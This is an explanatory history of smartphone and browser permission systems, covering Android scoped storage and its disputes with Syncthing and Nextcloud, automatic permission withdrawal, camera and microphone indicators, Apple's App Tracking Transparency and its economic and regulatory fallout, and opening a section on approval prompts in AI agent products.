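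Those folders can contain large files, such as a game's artwork and sound. Before scoped storage, a backup app could copy them from the shared area. Now it can copy the user's documents and photos, but it cannot fully back up another app's files, even if both the user and Google Play have approved all-files access.

MiXplorer and other file managers got around the restriction through gaps in Android's folder picker, which let them show people files they could no longer reach otherwise. Lei and colleagues describe how Android 12's picker blocked the main Android folder but not the folders inside it. Android 13 blocked those folders too, but people could still select an individual app's folder. A malicious app could have asked for the same folders, and Google closed the known gaps in Android 14.

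### How much risk the change removed

*PolyScope* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the benefit by counting attack operations, the ways access rules let one app tamper with files that another program uses. It compared fresh installations of eight Android releases. On a Pixel 3a, attack operations in the shared area fell from 527 under Android 9 to 241 under Android 11. On a Samsung Galaxy S20, they fell from 11,336 to 3,219.

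Much of the remaining risk on Samsung and OnePlus phones came from a modest number of preinstalled apps that still used the old rules. Lee and colleagues calculated that moving these apps to scoped storage would cut the number of potential attackers on those phones by at least 65%. The remaining potential attackers were file managers, which need broad access to work. In one case, a OnePlus 8T kept a system update in a folder that apps with the old access could reach, so a malicious app could replace the update before the phone installed it.

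These figures count possible attacks on new phones, so they don't show how many apps from Google Play gave up broad access. Counting permissions in manifests wouldn't show that either, because the old write permission no longer grants anything extra to apps that target Android 11 or later, even if the developer never removed it. Google reduced what these apps could reach without needing their developers to request less.

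Lei and colleagues report that scoped storage also disabled all the malicious advertising code that an earlier study had found sharing identifiers between apps. In their own tests, they found another way for apps to identify the same user, which required no permission.

### Syncthing and Nextcloud

Syncthing keeps folders identical across a person's computers and phones without storing the files in a cloud service. Its Android app needed all-files access, and Syncthing's *Releases* recorded in 2024 that Google Play was still rejecting new versions. In August the maintainer, Simon Frei, rewrote the store description to follow the wording of Google's permitted uses. In *Extend full description for all file access*, Frei (2024) called the main purpose of the change "dumb compliance".

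That October he announced the app would end with the December release. *Discontinuing syncthing-android* gives two reasons: Google had made publishing on its store "something between hard and impossible", and nobody was actively maintaining the app. A reply in the same thread stressed that the store was only one more discouragement for a project that had been "on life support for a long time".

Syncthing remained available on Android through Syncthing-Fork, a separate version. The fork faced removal from Google Play in February 2025, and another developer offered to take over publishing it there. *Syncthing-Fork* describes a Google Play edition that differs from the main one only where the store's rules require it. A synchronization app was therefore still possible under Google's policy, but the policy added work that the volunteers behind the original app were unwilling to keep doing.

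Nextcloud makes software for people and organizations to run their own cloud storage, and its Android app had roughly a million users on Google Play. In September 2024 Google refused an update to the app and told the company to use the picker interface or the media collections instead of the permission to access all files. Nextcloud appealed several times without success, then removed the permission so that it could publish bug fixes. After that, the app could upload photos and videos automatically, but no other files.

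Nextcloud's objection to the media collections was sound, since they do not include other apps' documents. Its objection to the picker, that the interface was for exposing Nextcloud's own files to other apps, was weaker, because an app can also use the interface to read and write files the user has chosen. Folder grants would have covered some of what Nextcloud's users wanted, but users could not have granted access to the whole phone at once.

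Nextcloud made the dispute public in 2025 and accused Google of favoring its own apps, some of which still had the permission. On 15 May Google offered to restore Nextcloud's access, and Nextcloud began preparing an update with full uploads. TechRadar's *Google backs down and restores Nextcloud app permission* also reported the reversal. As with Tasker, Google had rejected the same case in private appeals and changed its decision after the developer publicized it.

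### Tools that work on other apps' files

Scoped storage works well when a file has an obvious owner or type. A recorder keeps its own recordings, a music player reads audio, and a word processor opens the document its user picks. A synchronization tool has no fixed file type. One person uses it for photos, another for notes, and a third for a folder that several apps share, so its developer can't list in advance the files it will need.

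Google's *Use of All files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* lists permitted uses, including file managers, backup, antivirus and document management, and requires the access to serve the app's core functionality. A tool that fits none of the listed categories has to present itself as one of them or seek a temporary exception. In *Storage Access Framework Performance*, the developer of an emulator (a program that runs software made for another machine) complained that emulators were not on the list.

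The apps' design may be partly to blame. *How to deal with abysmal I/O performance on Android 10+?*, a discussion among Syncthing's users and contributors, quotes developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android. They argued that Syncthing should keep files in its own fast, private folder and offer them to other apps through the system picker. That would suit someone who just wants to carry copies of desktop files.

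A contributor answered that Syncthing exists to synchronize data that "belongs" to other apps. The camera would still save photos in its usual place, and a notes app would have to support Syncthing's folder before it could use the files there. One user found that the notes app Obsidian could not open Syncthing's private folder.

Folder grants were a compromise, because someone who synchronized three folders could approve access to just those three. But Syncthing's Android app was a wrapper around a desktop program that expects ordinary file paths. Using Android's folder picker properly might have meant rebuilding much of that program, and in several years nobody had volunteered to do it.

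## 2020–2026: withdrawing unused permissions and showing when access is used

People stop using an app but leave it on their phone, where it keeps its permissions, and they often forget which ones it has. Since 2020, Google and Apple have added measures that apply after a user grants a permission. Android and Chrome revoke permissions from software that people no longer use. Android and iOS also show people when an app uses the camera, the microphone or some other kinds of data.

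### How Android resets an unused app

Android 11, released in 2020, resets an app's runtime permissions if the user does not interact with the app for "a few months". Google's *App hibernation* gives no exact period, but billauer.co.il's *Android 12* reports that the setting on its author's phone was 7,776,000,000 milliseconds, or 90 days.

Opening the app, using its widget or responding to one of its notifications restarts the count, but dismissing a notification does not. The count also restarts when another program uses part of the app, so keyboards and password managers keep their permissions even if nobody opens them directly.

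Suppose someone installs a festival app in June, lets it read their location and then stops using it. In September, Android changes the location permission to "Deny", as the user could have done in the settings, and notifies them. If they open the app again the next summer, it has to ask for the permission again.

Android 12 added hibernation, which stops unused apps from running tasks in the background or receiving push notifications, and deletes their temporary files. The restrictions on an app end when the user opens it.

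Android exempts some apps from the reset, including those in a work profile, those that manage a company's devices and those that phone carriers need to provide their service. It also exempts apps without a launcher icon, though these are easy to forget. Developers of other apps can ask users to turn the reset off. Google suggests this for apps that work mainly in the background, such as those that report family members' locations or connect to a watch.

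### How many apps it reached

*What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, May 2021) reported that Android had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in the previous 14 days. The figure presumably counts copies on individual phones, not different apps. It shows how widely the rule was applied, but not how much it helped, because N-Marandi does not say how many of the apps had still been collecting data or how many people later granted the permissions again.

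At that point only phones with Android 11 had the feature. Visontay and Jiang (2021), in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, announced that Google would extend it to Android 6.0 through 10 with an update to Google Play services, the Google software that runs on most Android phones. Google planned to begin in December 2021, but XDA Developers' *Google will expand the permission auto-reset feature to Android 6.0+ devices* (2021) reported a delay to January.

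On every version, the reset is on by default only for apps that target Android 11 or later, though users can switch it on for older apps one by one. An app whose developer stopped updating it before Android 11 therefore keeps its permissions unless the user intervenes, and people are probably especially likely to forget abandoned apps.

### Apps that people rarely open but still need

CommonsWare's *Automatic Permission Removal* argued that the feature should not cause major problems for well-written apps, because their developers already had to handle users withdrawing permissions by hand, and because people would probably open a good app often enough to avoid a reset.

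The second argument fails for apps that people need only occasionally. One user wrote on billauer.co.il that Android 12 had hibernated his taxi app, his podcast app and Google Authenticator, which generates login codes. He seldom took taxis but would need one quickly if his car broke down, and he complained that a hibernated app could make him register again first. Google's documentation mentions only the loss of permissions and temporary files, so whether a user has to register again probably depends on how the app stores its data.

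The phone's log listed 1 January 1970 as the date he last used all three apps. Computers commonly show that date when they have no value stored, so Android may have had no record of his last use. He could exempt individual apps but found no lasting way to turn the feature off for all apps. When he raised the limit to 20 years, the phone reset it to 90 days within weeks.

This is one annoyed user's account, and Google has published no error rate to compare it with. A taxi app that has lost its location permission can ask for it again when the user next opens it. Hibernation is a bigger problem for a family-safety app that nobody opens until something goes wrong, because the app would stop reporting anyone's location until then.

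The rule also applies to use of the whole app rather than of each permission. Someone who uses a photo editor every day keeps all its permissions active, including access to contacts that it has never needed. Automatic withdrawal therefore removes access from forgotten apps but not from over-privileged apps that people still use.

### Chrome withdraws permissions from websites

Since 2023, Chrome has automatically removed permissions, including camera and location access, from websites that people no longer visit, according to Android Authority. Notifications need a different test, because a site can keep sending them to someone who never returns to it. In October 2025, Agarwal announced in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that Chrome would also withdraw notification permission, but only from sites that send many notifications and get very little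 response.

Users interact with less than 1% of notifications, according to Agarwal. In Google's tests, the change greatly reduced notifications but hardly reduced total clicks, and sites that sent fewer notifications got more clicks. The announcement gives no percentages for these results. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of value, since someone can read a storm warning without clicking on it.

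Chrome tells the user when it removes the permission, and the user can restore it or turn the feature off. Installed web apps are exempt. Separately, Google removes notification permission from sites its Safe Browsing service identifies as abusive, however often the user visits them.

### What the indicators and reports show

iOS 14, also released in 2020, puts a colored dot at the top of the screen while an app uses the microphone (orange) or the camera (green). gHacks' *Access Dots displays camera and microphone activity indicators on Android* explains that an app with permission could otherwise use either one covertly. Android 12 introduced a similar indicator in 2021, which starts as an icon and shrinks to a dot. Users can tap it to see which app is responsible and then withdraw the permission. Android 12 also added switches that cut off the camera or microphone for all apps at once,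 except during emergency calls.

Android's privacy dashboard shows a timeline of recent access. Apple's App Privacy Report, available since iOS 15.2, logs each time an app uses protected data and lists the internet domains the app contacts.

| Tool | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone dots | Camera and microphone | While in use |
| Android indicator | Camera and microphone; location since Android 17 | While in use, and for at least 5 seconds (10 for location) |
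| Android privacy dashboard, as announced in 2021 | Location, camera and microphone | Last 24 hours |
| App Privacy Report | Location, camera, microphone, contacts, photos and media library; domains contacted | Last 7 days |

According to Google's *Privacy indicators*, the location indicator appears only if the app is running in the foreground. It would therefore miss much of the hidden location access that Wijesekera and colleagues recorded in 2014.

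The App Privacy Report is off by default and records activity only after the user turns it on, so someone who turns it on because they suspect an app cannot see what the app did earlier.

None of these tools shows why an app accessed the data or what happened to it afterwards. Apple's *About App Privacy Report* refers people with such questions to the app's privacy policy, its privacy label in the App Store or the developer. The list of domains gives a partial answer, since it may show that an app contacts an advertising company. But it does not show what the app sent, and if the developer passes the data on from its own server, the list includes only that server.

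### Whether people notice a light or a dot

Researchers had doubts about such indicators before phones adopted them. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested the small light beside a laptop's webcam in 2014 (*Somebody's Watching Me?*). They told 98 people that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer, then switched the webcam on for ten seconds during a task. Afterwards, 28% mentioned the light when asked whether anything unexpected had happened, and 45% picked it from a list of possible events. The webcam's recordings showed 49% of participants looking towards the camera, which supports the higher figure. Only 5% noticed the light while filling in a paper questionnaire in front of the laptop, even when shown the list afterwards.

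*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023) tested the dot that Android shows when an app uses the camera or microphone. The 122 participants used realistic simulations of WhatsApp, Messenger, Spotify and Twitter on their own phones. In two of the four tasks, the simulated app turned on the camera or microphone without needing it, and the dot was the only sign. Everyone had just seen a demonstration of the dot, but only six of the 120 people whose results the researchers kept (5%) noticed. When the researchers showed the others screenshots of the task with the dot visible, only ten more found it.

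Both teams then tried more noticeable indicators. Portnoff and colleagues made a red camera symbol flash across the whole laptop screen before it shrank into a corner. Guerra and colleagues designed a notice that named the app and the resource, with pulsing red bands at the sides of the screen. The table shows how many people noticed each version. The last row is calculated from the results of two tasks.

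| Situation | Standard light or dot | Larger indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a video on the laptop | 41% | 93% |
| Writing on paper in front of the laptop | 5% | 59% |
| Using a phone app that turns on the camera or microphone unnecessarily | 11% | 71% |

A larger indicator clearly attracts more attention, but people may not understand it. Of the 44 people who were shown the red symbol during the video, 41 noticed it and only 11 reported that the webcam had been recording, though some may have ticked just one answer when they could have ticked several. Still, in a survey by the same team, 19 people said their webcam light had once come on when they weren't using the camera, and 18 had thought this was normal or their own mistake.

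Whether people notice a privacy indicator depends as much on what they are doing as on its design. In *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, Guerra, Milanese and colleagues tracked the eyes of 29 students while an indicator appeared for eight seconds. During a quiz, participants looked at Android's standard indicator for about one second on average. During a game, nobody looked at it, and a pulsing version did little better. Tracking eyes with a phone's camera is imprecise, but that can't explain such a large difference between the quiz and the game. A developer who wanted to record people unnoticed could have an app wait until they were busy.

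These experiments may underestimate how useful the indicators are, because people had nothing to lose and saw each one only briefly. A dot that stays on through an hour-long conversation gives the user more chances to notice it. But people who see the dot during every call may learn to ignore it.

### "Your location has been shared 5,398 times"

People have to notice an indicator while it is showing, but they can read a report of past access at any time. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) tested what people do with such a report. The researchers recruited 23 Android users whose phones still had App Ops, the settings screen that Google removed in late 2013, and followed them for 22 days in the summer of 2014.

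For the first week the researchers only recorded what apps accessed. In the second week they told participants about App Ops and let them use it. For the last eight days they also sent each person one full-screen message a day, at a random time. The message showed how many apps had accessed the person's location, contacts, calendar or call log, how many times they had done so, and the names of three of them. The person could open App Ops, ask for more detail or choose to keep sharing.

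| | App Ops alone (7 days) | App Ops and daily messages (8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reviewed their permissions | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| People who restricted any | 15 | 16 |
| Permissions restricted | 272 | 122 |
| Permissions restored | 1 | 6 |

Participants had already switched off much of what they objected to before the messages began, so the smaller number in the second column does not mean the messages failed. Interest in App Ops was also fading by then, with 39% of participants opening it on the tenth day of the study and 13% on the eleventh. Once the messages began, participants made 78% of their new restrictions within ten minutes of choosing the option in a message to change their settings. Five of the 16 people who restricted permissions in this period had restricted none the week before.

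The messages seem to have worked because the numbers were large. People were more likely to open App Ops when the message reported more accesses, especially to location. One participant who saw a count of 4,182 said he felt "followed by my own phone". He blocked a weather app's access to his location and then deleted the app.

"Shared" was a strong word for what the study measured. The counts came from Android's log of apps reading data, and an app that reads a location does not necessarily send it anywhere. A more neutral message might have had less effect.

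The effect also wore off quickly. In 41 cases, someone received a second message about the same kind of data four days after the first. People opened App Ops after 23 of the first messages but only 11 of the second. Some were probably satisfied with the changes they had already made. Others said the messages interrupted them at work or covered the app they were using. No group had App Ops for the whole period without messages, so the researchers could not tell exactly how many of the later changes the messages caused.

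Participants withdrew almost 400 permissions and restored only seven, in one case because copying and pasting had stopped working in Facebook. This agrees with the earlier AppFence tests of apps cut off from data, although people may not have noticed every failure in so short a time.

People see current dashboards only if they open them, so these dashboards lack the part of this study that worked best. Apple came closer in 2014, when it began occasionally asking iOS users whether an app should still be able to use their location in the background.

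The numbers may also mean little to people who do open a dashboard. In *A Big Step Forward?* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues discussed the App Privacy Report with 12 iPhone users, all students in their twenties at a Chinese university. From this small group, the researchers concluded that the report gave people little practical help, mainly because it did not explain the purpose of each access or what the listed domains were. They then used language models to infer the likely purpose from an app's behavior, description and privacy policy, and people who tried the result found it useful. An inferred purpose is still a guess, and it cannot cover what a company does with the data after it leaves the phone.

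### How a notice changed TikTok

In March 2020 the developers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk published research showing that many iPhone apps read the clipboard, which holds whatever the user last copied and can contain a password. iOS neither required permission for this nor showed users when it happened. TikTok, one of those apps, promised to stop.

On 22 June 2020 Apple released a test version of iOS 14 that showed a banner whenever an app read the clipboard. Within days Jeremy Burge, the founder of the reference site Emojipedia, posted a video of the banner appearing repeatedly as he typed in TikTok. The app was checking the clipboard every one to three keystrokes, according to iMore's *TikTok to end clipboard snooping following iOS 14 revelations*. Digital Trends' *iOS 14 reveals TikTok still accessing copied text on iPhone’s clipboard* noted that TikTok had promised months earlier to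 stop.

According to NDTV, TikTok said its clipboard checks were part of a spam-detection feature and that it had already sent Apple a version without the feature. Someone else caught LinkedIn doing much the same, and MobileSyrup reported that the company called it a bug and said it would stop. Sophos reported that 54 apps, including TikTok, had been found reading the clipboard.

The banner did not show what TikTok did with the text or whether any of it left the phone. Mysk told iMore that the spam explanation made some sense, but that a competent developer would have found a less intrusive method. The research in March had exposed the same behavior, and Schneier on Security's *iPhone Apps Stealing Clipboard Data* (2020) noted that the apps made headlines again only when many people began testing iOS 14. The banner gave users visible proof that they could film. Android 12 adopted a similar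 message the following year.

A few people with a test version noticed what TikTok was doing, and TikTok responded with an update that protected everyone who installed it. Most iPhone users never had to notice anything themselves. Felt and colleagues had hoped in 2012 that a well-informed minority would protect other users in this way.

Publicity works best against a popular app that does the same thing on every phone. If an obscure app turns on one person's microphone for a minute, that person is probably the only one who could see the indicator dot, and the experiments suggest they will miss it. Automatic withdrawal doesn't require them to notice anything, but it would protect them only if they had stopped using the app months earlier.

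## 2021–2026: App Tracking Transparency and the cost of asking first

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could by default read, without asking, an identifier that advertising companies used to follow people from one app to another. Apple then introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which requires developers to ask permission before reading it. Most people refused, and the change cost some companies so much that economists and competition authorities took an interest.

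### How the identifier linked an advertisement to a purchase

Every iPhone has an Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a code that identifies the device without naming its owner. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) explains how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used the IDFA to link purchases to advertisements. If someone tapped an advertisement for Nike shoes in a Meta app and then bought a pair in Nike's app, Nike would send Meta a record of the purchase with the phone's IDFA. Meta would match the IDFA to its own records and conclude that its advertisement had led to the sale.

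Nike learns which advertisement worked, and Meta learns what kind of person buys the shoes, so it can show the next advertisement to similar people. Advertisers could also choose their audience by the apps people had used.

Since iOS 14.5, released on 26 April 2021, an app receives the device's advertising identifier (IDFA) only if the user agrees to let it "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites". The buttons are "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the user refuses, Apple's rules also forbid the developer to link that person's data with other companies' data for advertising by any other means (Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, 2024), but withholding the IDFA does not enforce that rule.

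Meta can match a purchase this way only if both apps have the IDFA, so a user who refuses either app prevents the match. If 40% of people allowed each app and the two choices were independent, only 16% (0.4 × 0.4) would allow both. The real share would probably be higher, because someone who allows one app is more likely to allow another.

Apple offered advertisers a substitute that measures campaigns without identifying people. *Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games* (2021) describes how a developer gives each new user a conversion value. A game might use one value for players who have bought nothing and another for those who have spent more than $10. The developer can see each player's value but not which advertisement brought that player. Apple reports the values by campaign, so the developer can tell whether one campaign attracted bigger spenders than another.

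This system, SKAdNetwork, covers only apps from Apple's store. Apple's newer AdAttributionKit also covers other app stores and people who return to an app they already have, according to Edge226's *In-App Advertising in 2026* (2026). Meta began filling in the missing purchases with statistical estimates.

### From allowed to asked

iPhone users could already opt out of tracking before ATT, but they had to do it on their own initiative. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework (ATT)*, measured the effect of the new default with records of billions of advertisements shown in eight countries over 11 months. In the United States, the share of advertising on Apple devices that companies could track fell from 73% to 22%. Most of the drop came within three months, as people updated their phones.

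People's opinions of tracking can hardly have changed that much in three months. Before ATT, people who did not know or care about tracking counted as allowing it, whereas afterwards anyone who never answered a prompt counted as refusing.

People also refused tracking requests far more often than ordinary permission requests, of which they turn down about one in six. An app's features rarely need the IDFA, so someone who refuses tracking notices little or no loss.

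### Why published opt-in rates range from 11% to 50%

Early reports put the share of people who allowed tracking at 11–15%, according to PPC Land's *Adjust's 2026 mobile app report* (2026). Adjust, which measures advertising for app developers, reports an average of 35% for the first quarter of 2025 and 38% for the first quarter of 2026. AppsFlyer (2025), which sells similar services, reported 50% in April 2025, 15 percentage points above Adjust's average for the previous quarter.

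The opt-in rate depends heavily on whom a company counts. Users can block all apps from asking to track them, and some developers show a screen of their own before Apple's prompt. Suppose 1,000 people install a game, and 300 of them have blocked all tracking requests. The other 700 see the game's own screen about advertising, where 200 close the game. The remaining 500 see Apple's prompt, and 250 tap "Allow". The opt-in rate is then 50% of the people who saw Apple's prompt, or 25% of everyone who installed the game.

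| People counted | Calculation | Opt-in rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those who saw Apple's prompt | 250 ÷ 500 | 50% |
| Those the game was able to ask | 250 ÷ 700 | 36% |
| Everyone who installed the game | 250 ÷ 1,000 | 25% |

The 50% describes how people answer the prompt, but an advertiser needs the 25% to know how many players it can follow. AppsFlyer's announcement refers to "users" without specifying which ones. Kraft and colleagues counted advertisements instead of people, so someone who spends all day in one app affects their figure more than someone who opens it once.

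Overall consent rates also depend on the mix of apps and countries. In Adjust's latest figures, 39% of people allowed games to track them, but only 26% allowed news and other publications. In the study by Kraft and colleagues, consent rates ranged from 18% to 45% across the countries other than the United States.

AppsFlyer interprets the rise since 2021 as growing confidence among users. Developers have also had years to learn when and how to ask, and AppsFlyer recommends optimizing both. Some developers whose users mostly refused may have stopped asking. Any of these changes would raise the average.

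### What online shops lost

Meta estimated that Apple's change would cost it roughly $10 billion in advertising revenue in a year, according to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds*. Aridor and colleagues looked for the effect in data from advertisers.

The researchers first compared two kinds of Meta campaign run by the same advertisers. Some campaigns aimed for purchases outside Meta's apps and relied on data that ATT cut off. Others aimed only for clicks inside Meta's apps, which Meta could still see. Because Meta now missed some purchases, the researchers compared click rates instead. The click rate of purchase campaigns fell by 0.52 percentage points relative to that of click campaigns, a 37% drop from a starting rate of 1.4%.

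An earlier experiment inside Meta supports the same conclusion. Aridor and colleagues report that when Wernerfelt and colleagues (2022) ran campaigns without data from outside Meta, the median cost of winning a customer rose by 37%, and the effects were especially large for small businesses.

To measure the effect on sales, Aridor and colleagues split 1,801 online shops in half by how much of their revenue came through Meta. Over the next 18 months, the revenue of the more dependent half fell by 39.4% relative to the other half, and its orders fell by 22.3%. Smaller shops accounted for most of the decline. In a separate set of shops, the loss came mainly from new customers.

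The 39.4% looks too high to be the effect of ATT alone. In the year before the change, the median shop got about 1% of its revenue from visits that came directly from Meta, and about a quarter from all users of Apple's mobile devices. The 1% understates Meta's role because it leaves out people who saw an advertisement and returned later by another route. But the more dependent half still included many shops with little direct revenue from Meta. Any sales these shops lost to the less dependent half would also widen the measured gap between the two. In the version published in *Management Science*, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used several methods and gave a range of 8–40%, which is a better guide than the single figure.

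### Apps earned less from advertising but did not disappear

Developers who sell advertising space in their apps lost revenue too. Kraft and colleagues estimated that American developers' daily advertising revenue from Apple users fell by 19%, or about 10% when they included Android users. In the other countries, the losses ranged from about 1% to 12%.

Based on the American figures, an advertisement shown to someone who could not be tracked still earned about two-thirds as much as one shown to someone who could, assuming prices and the amount of advertising otherwise stayed the same.

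Critics had predicted that lower revenue would drive developers away. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues tested this in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (2026) by comparing apps in Apple's store with similar ones on Google Play over 18 months around the change. They estimated about 16% fewer new apps and 7% more departures than expected without the change. The number of new apps dropped sharply at first but recovered within weeks, so the researchers regard the drop as a period of adjustment.

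The developers who stayed in the store changed little. Apps contained slightly less advertising software and slightly more payment software, and the chance that a developer updated an app in a given month fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of 6.8%. Cheyre and colleagues had no data on profits, so they could not detect losses among developers who kept an app in the store but earned much less from it.

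Developers did not switch to charging users, either. The economist Reinhold Kesler followed more than 580,000 apps in Apple's store and found, according to PPC Land, that the share with an upfront price rose by only 0.071 percentage points relative to Google Play. The share offering in-app purchases rose by 0.104 points, but the two stores were already diverging on that measure before ATT.

The large losses for some shops are compatible with the small changes in the supply of apps. Aridor and colleagues studied businesses that buy advertising to find new customers, many of which depended heavily on one ad seller. App developers could still sell advertising space, though at a lower price, and keeping an existing app in the store costs little.

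### Who gained

Google gained some of the spending that Meta lost. Among advertisers that had relied most on Meta, Google's share of spending rose by about five percentage points, while TikTok's did not change. Google can track people across its search engine, YouTube, Maps and other services without the IDFA, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*.

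It is less clear whether Apple, which sells advertising in its own App Store, gained. A 2022 report that Apple commissioned found no significant benefit to the company, but MacRumors' *Apple-Commissioned Report Says App Tracking Transparency Hasn't Significantly Benefitted Company* (2022) noted that Apple had supplied no internal figures to support that finding. Aridor and colleagues did not examine Apple's revenue.

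Advertisers stayed on the iPhone. AppsFlyer reports that their spending on Apple's platform grew by 26% from 2023 to 2024, compared with 10% on Android.

Users gained a real choice about one form of tracking, with little apparent downside inside their apps. The average app price barely moved, app ratings changed very little, and Kesler found no increase in one-star reviews that mentioned advertisements. Users may have missed out on small shops they would have liked, but none of these studies measured that.

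### Tracking without the identifier

When a user refuses tracking, the app is reliably denied the IDFA. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined two versions of each of 1,759 apps from the UK App Store, one from before iOS 14 and one updated to comply with the new rules. It found that ATT stopped apps from collecting the IDFA, as Apple had promised, which made tracking harder, particularly for smaller data brokers.

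Many of the updated apps still collected other information about the device. A company can combine details such as the model, language and system version until few phones match, a method called fingerprinting. Unlike the IDFA, a fingerprint gives only a probable match. Companies can also use these details to sort people into groups for advertising, which Kollnig and colleagues call cohort tracking. Their finding shows that apps collected the information needed for both methods, but not how often companies used it that way.

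Two companies that both know a customer's email address, such as a shop and a social network, can also use it to match their records without reading anything from the phone. Kesler found that apps launched after ATT were more likely to report collecting data tied to a named user, especially contact details. Among the older apps that survived until 2025, the share reporting such data rose from 10.4% to 24.1%.

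Part of that increase may come from changes in reporting. The figures come from the privacy labels that Apple has required for new and updated apps since December 2020. Most apps had no label in 2021, but 85% had one by 2025, so some developers were probably reporting old practices for the first time. Kollnig and colleagues also found that some labels were wrong, particularly those of less popular apps.

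Companies with many services of their own don't need these methods. Apple defines tracking as combining data across different companies, so ATT does not require Meta to ask before combining data on what someone does on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. That definition favors large companies, including Apple, over small ones.

### A stricter prompt for rivals than for Apple

Apple uses what people download and buy to choose the advertisements it shows them. It does not show the ATT prompt for this because it combines only its own data. Apple's personalized advertising was on by default for the first few months after ATT began. In September 2021 Apple started asking for consent, but with a different prompt that described the benefits and made the option to agree more prominent. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who points out that the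 button to refuse comes first in the prompt for other companies' apps and last in Apple's own.

To test how much the difference matters, Baviskar and colleagues showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and the United Kingdom either the ATT prompt or a version of Apple's own prompt, each naming a company they knew, such as Nike or Facebook. With the ATT prompt, 13% said they would agree, compared with 25% for Apple's version. Among people who said they liked personalized advertisements, the gap was 15.1 percentage points. The ATT prompt also made people 9.2 points more likely to believe, wrongly, that agreeing would give the app their location.

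Two of the five researchers worked for Meta, and a third had consulted for it. Participants also answered a survey question instead of making a real choice on their phones. But the random assignment makes the comparison between prompts fairly convincing, and the result is not entirely favorable to Meta, since three-quarters of people still refused when they saw Apple's friendlier wording. The design of the ATT prompt explains part of the low opt-in rate, but most people would apparently have refused anyway.

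### The French, Italian and German cases

Competition authorities objected to how Apple treated other companies, not to its protecting privacy. European privacy law already required app publishers to ask for consent to personalized advertising. The ATT prompt does not meet the law's requirements, so publishers had to show their own consent request as well as Apple's. According to the Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's competition authority, people could see up to four consent dialogues in another company's app but no more than two in Apple's own apps.

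France fined Apple €150 million on 31 March 2025 for its conduct between April 2021 and July 2023. In *Ciblage publicitaire* (2025), the Autorité de la concurrence accepted the aim of ATT but concluded that Apple's implementation was neither necessary nor proportionate. It also found that small publishers suffered most because they depend on other companies' data to fund their apps. Apple appealed. The Paris Court of Appeal refused in April 2026 to exclude the advertising associations that had brought the complaint, and had not ruled on the merits by mid-October, according to Gupta (2025), in *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

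The Italian Competition Authority (2025) then fined Apple about €98.6 million on 22 December 2025. It argued that Apple could have protected users just as well by letting developers get consent in a single step. Apple said it would appeal and defended its "strong privacy protections" (TechCentral.ie, *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature*, 2025).

Germany's case ended in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple rejected the Bundeskartellamt's assessment but offered binding commitments, which PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) describes in detail:

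- Apple will remove the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the prompt, and make its wording and order of options more like those of Apple's own.
- Publishers may write up to 4,000 characters about why they want the data, instead of one or two sentences.
- Publishers may combine Apple's request with the one that privacy law requires, in which case one answer settles both.
- If a publisher keeps the requests separate but lets Apple's prompt mention the earlier consent, it may not show that prompt to someone who has already refused.

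The commitments last seven years, and an independent trustee will monitor them. They cover users in Germany, but Apple plans to make the changes in almost all EU countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* (2026). Apple maintained that the existing prompt was clear and effective, and said Germany's data protection authorities agreed. Those authorities support ATT as policy but do not consider it legally necessary.

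In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) called the decision absurd and argued that it weakens people's protection against the advertising industry. In *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, Dachwitz (2026) expected the requests to become longer and more complicated. On the other side, ZAW (2026), an association of the German advertising industry, saw a basis for companies to claim damages from Apple.

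The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said the aim was a free and informed decision, not a higher consent rate. Allowing explanations of up to 4,000 characters may work against that aim. Explanations tend to raise approval, and Shen and colleagues found that many iPhone users do not realize developers write them. A publisher's case for advertising could therefore look like advice from Apple.

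Removing the warning symbol corrects an imbalance between Apple and its competitors, but adding a warning to Apple's own prompt would have corrected it too. The Bundeskartellamt's decision is dated 13 August 2026, and Apple has four months to comply after formally receiving the decision, so the deadline is 13 December at the earliest. Nobody has yet measured how people answer the new prompt.

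## 2023–2026: permission prompts in AI agent products

A phone app asks for camera access once and the user's answer stays in effect, but an AI agent can ask for approval before each action, such as running a particular command, sending a particular email or opening a particular website. Products differ in how many of these requests they show the user, and some now use another model to answer them.

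### From connecting an account to approving an action

Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can work in a person's email or calendar once the person has signed in and granted the scopes the chatbot requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that broad scopes reveal little about what an agent's tools can do. Three people labelled 120 tools by their actions, such as reading, sending, deleting or spending. Assigning each tool a read, write or administrator scope and inferring its actions from that scope reproduced the full labels for only 16.7% of the tools, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read the tools' descriptions.

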